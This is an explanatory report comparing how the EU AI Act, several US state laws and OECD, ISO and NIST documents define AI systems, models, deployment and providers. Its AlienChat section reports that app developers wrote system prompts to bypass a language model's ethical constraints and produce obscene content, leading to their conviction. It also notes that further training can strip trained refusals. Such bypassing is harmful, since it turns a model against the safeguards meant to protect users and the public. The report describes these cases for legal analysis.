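# How AI rules and standards define model, system, agent and deployment

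## Why do AI rules need definitions, and which documents are compared?

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) appear in statutes, technical standards, company policies and contract clauses. They place duties on the people who build, sell or use AI, and each duty depends on a defined term. For example, if a law requires a company to publish a safety report before it "deploys" a "frontier model", the company has to work out whether its product is a frontier model and whether what it plans to do counts as deploying it. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have written these definitions separately and for different purposes, so one document can cover a product that another does not.

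A legal duty applies only when the facts meet the law's definitions, however risky the product may be. New York's lawmakers changed one such definition in their main AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before it had come into effect. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which its first version identified by the computing they used. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that an amendment replaced this test with a requirement of more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A start-up with enormous computing bills and few customers could therefore drop out of the class without changing its models or its conduct.

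### The parts of a chatbot

A recruitment agency might offer a chatbot on its website to answer applicants' questions. The chatbot runs on an AI model, which the agency rents from the company that developed it. The model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which software feeds passages of text into the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The software repeats this across trillions of words.

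The model's weights don't change once training ends. When an applicant asks whether her references have arrived, the developer's computers run the finished model to produce a reply. Engineers call this step inference, and the model doesn't learn from it.

The agency can still change how the chatbot behaves. It can write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every conversation ("answer in the agency's name; do not discuss salaries"). It can also connect tools, which are other programs the model can use, such as the applicant database or a calendar for booking interviews. Neither of these changes the weights, but fine-tuning does, through a further, shorter round of training, perhaps on ten thousand of the agency's past conversations. An applicant might not notice whether a new prompt or fine-tuning had changed the chatbot's manner, but some laws treat the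 two quite differently.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Doubling both the weights and the text gives 1.8 × 10²⁶. The Californian, New York and Illinois laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which only the larger model exceeds. Those laws also count the developer's later fine-tuning, but not a new system prompt or the millions of replies to applicants.

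### Object, event and actor

Every duty in these documents has an object (the thing the rule covers), an event (what starts the duty) and an actor (the person who must carry it out). A mismatch in any one of them changes the outcome, as in the example of the agency's chatbot.

Under the European Union's AI Act, what is regulated depends mainly on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the "high-risk" uses that carry the Act's heaviest duties for systems. A chatbot that tells applicants the office hours is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the agency uses it to rank their CVs, even if the model's weights stay the same. The three American state laws determine what they regulate by how much computing went into the model, not by its purpose, so the chatbot's new task makes no difference under them.

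Legislators can also change what a term covers after a law has passed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine when AI inside a product is high-risk. An AI feature that only makes a lift more convenient or efficient now falls outside the term, unless its failure would endanger someone.

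Duties also depend on how a law defines the event that triggers them. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a developer that lets only its own engineers use the model doesn't have to publish the report. Under a separate duty, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

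According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act defines a provider as any person or organisation, public or private, that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it. To count as a provider, it must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges money. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in "a personal non-professional activity". The Act uses the term "operators" for providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the duties of these six roles and their dealings with one another.

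One company can hold two of these roles or change roles. If the agency buys a finished chatbot from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency builds the chatbot itself on a rented model and runs it under its own name, it is both. If it buys a question-answering chatbot and uses it to rank CVs, Article 25 makes the agency the provider of a high-risk system, and the vendor stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the vendor must then hand over documentation, disclose known failings and give technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the vendor had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the agency can have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to meet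 them.

Californian law gives the agency no role. Its main actor is the "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and the agency has done neither.

Defining what an AI law covers is harder than it may appear. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the two classes of developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does fairly well on the first two criteria, but it measures the effort put into a model and only indirectly the model's danger. A test of what the finished model can do would fit the law's purpose better, but nobody could apply it before training. The EU relies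 more on interpretation. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* sets out the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on several points, including the definition of an AI system and the rules on substantial modification.

### The documents and their legal force

Four of the documents are binding law. The EU AI Act, a June 2024 regulation, applies directly in every member state and covers AI across the economy. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information from providers of the most advanced models, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

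The state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of very large models and address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The three laws share most of their wording. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls their thresholds "materially identical" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the laws as a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

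That is fair for the main definitions, but the duties attached to them vary. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and only Illinois requires an independent audit. The wording also differs slightly. In California, giving someone access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, a text from before final passage, adds "researching" to that exception. Giving a university laboratory access to study a model without evaluating it would fall within the Illinois exception, but arguably outside California's.

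Congress has not passed an equivalent law. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. All three state laws let developers meet some or all of their duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted and the state accepts it.

The remaining documents bind organisations less strongly or less directly. The AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards organisations, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. Much of its vocabulary comes from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms and imposes no duties. A certificate under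 ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. The Act gives that advantage to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but only once they are listed in the EU's Official Journal.

AI developers first published safety policies as promises that nobody outside the company could enforce. These policies set out the conditions under which a developer would hold back a model or add safeguards. SB 53 changed this by requiring large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. Both laws require the framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new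 transparency report, so the developer helps define when its own reporting duty applies.

Procurement terms, the conditions that public bodies attach when they buy AI, bind only the parties to the contract. They can cover more than a statute, though, because a buyer may define "system" or "incident" as broadly as the seller will accept.

### When each law applies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and all its rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and by a year for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. Legislators did this because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the new dates, and the Future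 of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) adds a deadline for the EU's own large databases. In New York, the EconoTimes report *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a registration process already open to large developers in November 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU: definitions, AI literacy, first eight prohibitions | European Commission |
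| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission |
| 1 January 2026 | California: SB 53 | Latham & Watkins |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: transparency rules; enforcement against providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August | European Union |
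| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act. Illinois: disclosure statements and whistleblower protection | Latham & Watkins; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: high-risk uses in Annex III | European Union |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: safety frameworks and audits | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 2 August 2028 | EU: high-risk AI in regulated products | European Union |
| 2 August 2030 | EU: older high-risk systems for use by public authorities | European Union |
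| 31 December 2030 | EU: AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems | Future of Privacy Forum |

In December 2026, the agency's CV-ranking chatbot already meets the definition of a high-risk system, but the duties for such systems are still a year away. A high-risk system that is on the market before its duties take effect stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. That test suits a lift controller better than a hosted chatbot, which has no units to count and which the vendor may revise every week.

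### Three kinds of difference

Two documents sometimes use the same word with different meanings, and "deploy" is the clearest example. In California, a developer deploys a model by releasing it to others. In the EU, the deployer is whoever uses the system at work. A recruitment agency that uses an AI system is therefore a deployer in the EU, but it hasn't deployed anything in the Californian sense. A compliance officer who copies a "deployment" checklist from one jurisdiction to the other will assign the work to the wrong company.

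The documents also use different words for the same thing. The EU's AI Act refers to "learnable parameters" and California's SB 53 to "model weights", and both mean the numbers that training adjusts. That difference is harmless, but it is more troublesome that the EU's "AI system" and California's "artificial intelligence model" have nearly the same definition. Both describe something machine-based that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A reader who matched the laws by their vocabulary would pair California's "model" with the EU's "model" and miss the closer match with "AI system".

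The third difference is that one document has a concept another lacks. The state laws have no counterpart to the EU's "deployer", so a business that uses a frontier model carelessly has no duties under them. The AI Act's list of definitions has no entry for an agent, although its new Annex XIV, a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, mentions "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies. Careful translation can resolve a difference in wording, but only the legislator can add a missing concept.

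## What counts as an AI system?

Most of these documents define an "AI system", and most of the definitions are based on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD adopted it in 2019 as part of a non-binding recommendation and revised it in November 2023. The US Congress, NIST and the EU's legislators adapted its wording. A modern chatbot counts as AI under every version, but a bank's credit-scoring formula or a list of hand-written rules may not.

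### The definitions side by side

The US row below gives the definition of "artificial intelligence" that Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (title 15 of the US Code). Presidents Biden and Trump used it in six executive orders, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of AI definitions from Aspen Digital. The ISO wording is taken as reproduced in FAME's glossary for automated driving, *Artificial intelligence system (AI system)* (2025).

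| Document | Kind of thing | Objectives | What it does | Outputs | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | machine-based system | human-defined | makes outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | varying levels of autonomy |
| OECD, revised 2023 | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | infers from input how to generate outputs | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | systems vary in both |
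| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | infers from input how to generate outputs | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | varying levels of autonomy; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | engineered system | human-defined | generates outputs | content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | neither, in the defining sentence |
| NIST framework | engineered or machine-based system | "a given set of objectives" | generates outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | varying levels of autonomy |
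| US Code | machine-based system | human-defined | perceives, abstracts into models automatically, uses the models to form options | predictions, recommendations, decisions | neither |

The 2019 text assumes that people set a system's objectives. The revision and the AI Act also cover implicit objectives. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat an objective as explicit if the developer codes it directly, for instance as an error to minimise. An implicit objective is one that somebody has to deduce from the system's behaviour or training data. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, repeats the example of a self-driving car, whose explicit objective is to get from A to B and whose implicit objectives include not killing pedestrians. In a chapter of the Aspen handbook, Margaret Mitchell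 objects that the new wording drops the human developers from the definition. The wording does drop them, but the AI Act covers them in its separate definition of a provider.

"Infers" is the hardest word to interpret in the EU text. Engineers use "inference" for running a finished model, but the Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" more widely and applies it mainly to the building phase, when a system acquires its method of producing outputs. On that reading, the word covers much of what engineers call training, and whether a program is AI depends on how it was built as well as what it does. Mitchell adds that in everyday English "infer" suggests thinking, and that many older AI programs, which followed rules, don't infer in either sense.

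The EU definition requires autonomy, but this is easy to meet. Even if a person types in every input, the system is independent enough if it works out an output that nobody specified exactly. Adaptiveness, which the Commission equates with learning during use, is optional, so a chatbot whose weights never change after release qualifies. The choice between "engineered" and "machine-based" matters least, because every program in dispute is both designed by people and run on machines.

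### Who copied whom

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 official and technical documents, shows that the OECD's expert group based its concept of an AI system on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the textbook, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The US Congress copied nearly all of the OECD's 2019 definition, but left out autonomy and added three functions from the expert group's longer version: perceiving, abstracting those perceptions into a model, and using that model. According to a note in NIST's framework, its definition is adapted from both the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989.

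The OECD and the EU borrowed from each other's definitions of an AI system. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act adopted the OECD's reference to "human-defined" objectives, added "content" to the outputs and restricted AI to software built with techniques on an annexed list. In November 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the annex and introduced the word "infers". In June 2023 the European Parliament replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit" and referred to "physical" environments where the OECD had "real" ones. Trincado Castán finds all of these changes in the OECD's revision of November 2023. The revision also added adaptiveness after deployment, which EU negotiators included in the AI Act when they settled its text a month later.

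According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD's explanatory memorandum lists alignment with the EU's work as one purpose of revising its definition, and the OECD's idea of a "model" changed too. Because neither body reached its wording independently, the close match between the OECD and EU definitions is weak evidence that either is right. The Aspen handbook lists the AI Act among the texts that used the OECD's 2019 definition, but the terms "infers" and "explicit or implicit" in the final Act match the revised version. The US Code still uses the 2019 wording.

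Adams and colleagues sort legal definitions of AI into four lineages, including the OECD's. Another began with a 2018 US defence act, which describes AI in five alternative ways, including as any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Mark Dalton, who wrote the chapter on this lineage, thinks the definition's breadth helped the Defense Department coordinate and fund its programmes, but also let people relabel ordinary software as AI to win money. Under a regulation, people instead have a reason to avoid the label, because it brings duties.

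The third lineage defines systems by their role in decisions rather than by the technology they use. It comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019 and never passed, which would cover any "automated decision system". The last lineage is the EU's category of general-purpose AI, which covers models with many uses.

Governments also combine definitions from different sources. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources takes its definition of "AI system" from the OECD and its definition of "artificial intelligence" from ISO, which defines AI as a field of research and development. The US Code, by contrast, defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system.

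### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines in February 2025 and adopted the final version in July. They divide Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. A system need not have all seven throughout its life, since some may be present only during development.

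Inference separates AI from other software, and the Commission recognises two kinds of technique that make it possible. Machine learning systems, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and language models, learn from data how to perform a task. Logic- and knowledge-based systems apply knowledge that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did.

Four groups of software fall outside:

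- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a learned model that helps a satellite operator to allocate bandwidth
- basic data processing, such as database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by hand-written rules
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

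These boundaries are less firm than the examples make them look. The guidelines exclude the chess program, yet they list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that make software AI. They also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, although a method's age doesn't affect how much harm it can do.

Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and bioengineers in Pisa, apply the draft guidelines to robotic knee and ankle prostheses in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*. They conclude that a component which detects contact with the ground by checking whether a signal exceeds a user-set threshold is a plain rule and falls outside the definition. But if an expert encodes "if this, then that" rules for controlling the leg, those may count as a knowledge-based approach and fall inside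 it. An engineer would struggle to draw the line between the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

### Three test cases

Suppose a bank runs three programs. The first is a rule engine that staff wrote by hand: it refuses a loan to anyone who has missed three payments in the past year or whose debts exceed half their income. The chatbot answers customers' questions with a language model. The credit score uses logistic regression, a statistical method more than half a century old, to estimate the probability p that an applicant will default:

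p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 0.8m − 0.5y

Here m is the number of payments missed in the past year and y the number of years in the current job. For an applicant with three missed payments and two years in the job, z is −0.6 and p is about 35%. In this invented example, software calculated that the values −2, 0.8 and −0.5 best fitted the bank's records of past loans.

| Definition | Rule engine | Credit score | Chatbot |
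|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | yes | yes | yes |
| OECD, revised 2023 | doubtful | yes | yes |
| EU AI Act, read with the guidelines | no, unless it counts as knowledge-based | disputed | yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | yes | yes | yes |
| NIST framework | yes | yes | yes |
| US Code | no | yes | yes |

These answers follow the wording, some of which a court or agency might read more narrowly. The rule engine qualifies under the OECD's 2019 text, ISO/IEC 22989 and the NIST framework because they require little more than outputs that serve an objective. It doesn't qualify under the US Code, which requires a system to form its models in "an automated manner", because the bank's staff formed this one by hand. Congress had slightly changed the wording of the OECD's expert group, which allowed a system to form its models "manually or automatically". Under the OECD's revision, the answer depends on the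 meaning of "infers". The OECD counts knowledge-based approaches as AI, which would cover an expert system but perhaps not two fixed cut-offs.

The credit score matters most, because Annex III of the AI Act makes assessing people's creditworthiness a high-risk use. The guidelines exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and give "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples. Rossi and colleagues see no problem with this, because they consider regression to be optimisation, not learning from data, and think a system that only optimises is outside the Act.

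The exclusion can also be read as covering only tools that make a calculation faster. On this reading, it would not cover a credit score, which is used to assess people. This fits the rest of the guidelines better, because they treat fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, and a score fitted to repaid and unpaid loans learns in the same way. The Council's 2022 draft had also named logistic regression among the techniques it covered. A cautious bank would assume that its score is an AI system.

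It is still odd that the classification depends on how the formula was produced. A credit committee could write the same formula by choosing 0.8 and 0.5 from experience. Every applicant would receive the same score, but the formula would now be a rule "defined solely by natural persons", which the Act's recitals exclude from the definition of an AI system.

A chatbot built on a language model clearly counts as an AI system, even under the three definitions that don't mention "content", because its replies are predictions of text. The Parliament reasoned similarly when it removed "content" from its draft and explained in a recital that "predictions" included content. A chatbot that only plays back scripted answers is a rule engine, even if its seller calls it AI.

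### Broad or narrow?

Trincado Castán describes how the argument over the AI Act's definition centred on the rule engine and the credit score. Supporters of a broad definition focus on the person affected. They argue that someone refused a loan is no better off because the program was simple, so the law should regulate uses and ignore technique. Some suggested renaming the law a "Software Act". The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act takes this broad approach and would deliberately cover a spreadsheet if a decision was based on its result.

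Opponents answered that a broad definition would burden firms whose software raises no new problems. Estimates of compliance costs ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, though their accuracy is contested. Opponents also considered the American bill a poor precedent, because it would apply only to large companies, while the AI Act covers small ones too. They wanted the law to focus on opaque and unpredictable systems, mostly machine learning. A draft opinion from the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee would have excluded logic-based systems.

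If a law defines AI systems narrowly, a developer can escape it by changing technique. Rule-based systems also carry their own risks. They can explain their answers, and a plausible explanation may persuade users to follow bad advice.

The AI Act combines a fairly broad definition of an AI system with a short list of regulated uses. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The law firm Linklaters suggests in a client note, *EU*, that the grey area in the definition may matter little, because the heavily regulated uses will generally need technology that is clearly AI. Credit scoring is an exception, since a simple regression can be enough. A broad definition is easier to justify when the list of uses already leaves out harmless software, because excluding old techniques would then give ordinary firms little extra relief and might remove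 protection from people the list was meant to cover.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, not a particular product. The organisation sets the scope, and the certifier examines the arrangements within it. A bank could certify the AI work of its Dublin office and leave out the Madrid team that runs the credit score. Even if the scope included that team, the certificate wouldn't establish whether the score is an AI system under Article 3(1), whether it is high-risk or who its provider is.

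A certificate's scope matters when a law gives organisations a legal benefit for following a standard. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a safe harbour to organisations that followed a recognised framework such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001, according to Adams and colleagues. A regulator or customer who receives a certificate needs to check whether its scope statement covers the product in question.

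## Where does a model end and a system begin?

The definitions of an AI system leave open which parts of it make up the model. This matters in the EU because the AI Act sets separate duties for providers of high-risk systems (Article 16) and providers of general-purpose AI models (Article 53). If a recruitment agency builds a CV-ranking chatbot on a rented general-purpose model, the model's developer has the duties for the model and the agency has those for the system. When the chatbot goes wrong, both companies need to know whether the model or another part of the system caused the problem.

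Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, addresses the boundary between model and system. It guides interpretation but imposes no duties. Under the recital, AI models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, so a file of weights on a disk is not a system. The recital doesn't list what belongs to the model. The only type of model the Act defines is the "general-purpose AI model", which it identifies by the range of tasks the model can perform. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who studied the Act's drafts, also favoured capabilities as the basis for defining a "foundation model", a related term from the negotiations. A regulator can use capabilities to help choose which models to cover, but not to decide whether a filter or a prompt is part of a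 model.

Other documents also define models less often than systems. Sun and colleagues reviewed official and technical documents, along with 37 academic papers selected from 896. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The ratio is rough because they counted some definitions twice and many sources paraphrase one another. Some of the definitions describe a model as the product of training, while others describe it as a representation of something, such as the outside world.

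### How the OECD changed the meaning of "model"

In 2019 the OECD's expert group defined a model as an "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". It divided an AI system into sensors, which take in information, an "operational logic", which turns that information into instructions, and actuators, which carry them out. In a warehouse robot, the model would be the map of the shelves and the prediction of what happens if the robot turns left, and the operational logic would choose the turn. Russell and Norvig's textbook makes a similar division, in which a model predicts the effects of actions and another part of the program picks an action.

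The OECD blurred the line between model and system in 2022, when it simplified its diagram and replaced the operational logic with an "AI model". In the new diagram, the model received the system's inputs and produced its outputs. The written definition still described a model as a representation, but the OECD added that a model "interacts" with its environment. Sun and colleagues object that only a system can interact with an environment. In a program that plays a computer game, for example, the model assigns a probability to each possible move, and the surrounding software makes the move.

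A 2024 OECD memorandum describes a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". It repeats ISO's definition of a model as a representation, but also counts input-output functions, such as decision trees and neural networks, as models. Under this wider usage, a warehouse robot with no map would contain a model if a neural network turned its camera images directly into steering commands, even though engineers call some systems of this kind "model-free".

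The new meaning suits language models better. A model that has only learned to predict text can be described as a representation of that text. Fine-tuning makes it a less faithful representation, because the finished chatbot is much less offensive than the writing it learned from, yet nobody in the industry considers it less of a model. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that "representation" no longer describes what developers mean by "model". They are probably right about language models, but if a model is whatever turns a system's inputs into its outputs, prompts and filters could count as parts of it.

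The OECD could accept that ambiguity because its text deliberately leaves liability aside, but it is a problem for the AI Act, which assigns duties based on whether something is a model or a system. On the broadest reading, an agency that writes a new system prompt has changed the model and must consider whether it now has a model provider's duties, while on a narrow reading it has changed only its own system.

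### A test for each component

Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition of a model. They take three criteria from the OECD's 2024 text: a part of the model is a core component that the system needs for inference, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after release. They then shorten the test to whether an element is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The shorter test works better for a system that keeps learning in use, because it does not depend on whether the parameters stay fixed.

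The table applies their test to the agency's chatbot.

| Element | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers that training sets | yes |
| Architecture | the exact calculations that use the weights | yes, by a separate argument |
| Applicant's question | data passing through the system | no |
| System prompt | a standing instruction in text | no |
| Retrieval database | documents the software looks up before the model replies | no |
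| Temperature | a setting for how varied the replies are | no |
| Hand-written filter | a rule that blocks replies containing listed words | no |
| Trained filter | a small neural network that detects harmful text | in some cases |
| LoRA adapter | a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning | yes |
| Mixture of experts | groups of weights, a few of which process each token | yes, all as one model |

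Architecture fails the test as worded, because engineers design it rather than training. Sun and colleagues include it because software needs a specification of which numbers to multiply, and in what order, to produce a reply from the weights. They use "architecture" to mean this full specification, not a family of designs such as the transformer, which most language models use.

Temperature shows how much a setting outside the model can do. At each step the model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

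pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature. If only two candidates remain, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of selection at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the replies more predictable but doesn't change the weights or the scores.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with less computing power. It freezes a table of original weights, W, and trains two thinner tables, B and A. The software then adds their product to W: W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, training sets only 65,536 new numbers, or 0.4% as many. The agency could store these numbers, called an adapter, in a separate file, but they can't produce an answer without W. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as one model if they produce an inference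 together and can't produce it separately, so the adapter belongs to the model. The same rule makes a mixture of experts one model, even though a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of its groups of weights. Fine-tuning in this way makes the agency the author of part of the model, which writing a prompt does not.

Data can belong to either the model or the system. Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model, because it shapes the weights, and data that the software looks up while running to the system. An applicant's CV in the retrieval database therefore belongs to the system, and the agency can delete it. If the agency used the same CV for fine-tuning, the CV belongs to the model, and deleting the file would not change the weights.

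### Two pairs of definitions and some hard cases

Sun and colleagues give a conceptual and an operational definition of each term. Conceptually, a model is a computational construct that makes inferences and forms the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system, while a system takes inputs from an environment and influences one through its outputs. These definitions are meant to guide revisions when the technology changes. Under the operational definitions, which are for regulators and courts to apply, a model is "trained parameters and their architecture". A system is one or more models, an interface that exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. Both pairs of definitions agree with recital 97, since a model by itself has no interface. In 2024, Lee Sharkey and others had proposed that a model could also be a system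 without added components.

A trained safety filter is hard to classify under the test. Suppose the agency's supplier adds a small neural network that checks each draft reply and blocks those with instructions for making weapons. The filter has trained parameters, so it may count as part of a model under Sun and colleagues' tables. But in discussing EU law, they place output filters in the system, outside the model. Their rule for combining trained parts can reconcile the two positions. The filter can classify text without the language model, so it is better seen as a second model inside the same system. Replacing it would change the system but not the language model.

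When a developer trains the language model itself to refuse such requests, the chatbot might behave just as it would with a filter outside the model, but the safeguard is in the weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights also obtains the trained refusals, though further training may remove them. They get a separate filter only if the developer supplies it too.

Companies also sell weights, prompts and filters together and call the whole package a "model". Sun and colleagues argue that if the package contains a general-purpose model, the seller has a model provider's duties, whatever else it contains. EU law encourages this bundling. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for these providers lists input and output filters and staged access among the suitable measures.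 A provider can therefore meet a duty about its model by adding parts outside the model, so a regulator who examined only the weights would miss some of the safeguards.

The companies' documents reflect the change in what they sell. OpenAI published a "model card", a description of a model's abilities, limits and risks, for GPT-3 in 2020, and changed the name to "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same change in 2025, between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card in late 2025, although it covers "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Readers can't reliably tell from the title whether the tests concern the weights alone or the product with its filters.

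Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman, two specialists whom Sun and colleagues cite, suggest that each provider should state in its documentation where its model ends. That would help customers, but it would also let a provider influence which later changes count as changes to its model. Sun and colleagues support the idea and accept such private arrangements as long as every duty falls on an identifiable party. If a technical definition is too narrow for a law's purpose, they would rather have legislators name the extra components than stretch the word "model".

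Rented models raise a similar problem. The agency reaches its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text and receive replies. An API is an interface, so on a literal reading the developer already supplies a system. Sun and colleagues still treat the developer as the model's provider and separately consider the duties of whoever builds an application on it. This division is sensible, but it comes from asking who controls each part rather than from the definitions alone.

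### The AlienChat conviction

A Shanghai court had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's output when one company had built the model and other people had built the app. Two developers launched the app, a companion chatbot called AlienChat, in 2023 using a language model from abroad. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. China Daily reports that the court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

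*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (The Star, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, the app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. The court relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of the chats, or 29%.

According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the language model and that their app merely exposed it. The court found that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* adds that the defendants set up popularity rankings and rewards, which helped the content spread. Prompts, rankings and rewards belong to the system under the component test, and Sun and colleagues say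 their definitions lead to the court's conclusion.

The test shows that the developers changed the system and not the model, but it can't show how much of the output those changes caused. Every chat in the sample came from the finished app, so the 29% figure doesn't show what the same model would have written under a neutral prompt. An expert could test the model that way. The court's wording also blurs the boundary, at least in English translation, because it says the developers were "training" the app into a tool for obscene output, although the method it identifies is prompting. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the appeal in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on the technology.

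### Italy's order against ChatGPT

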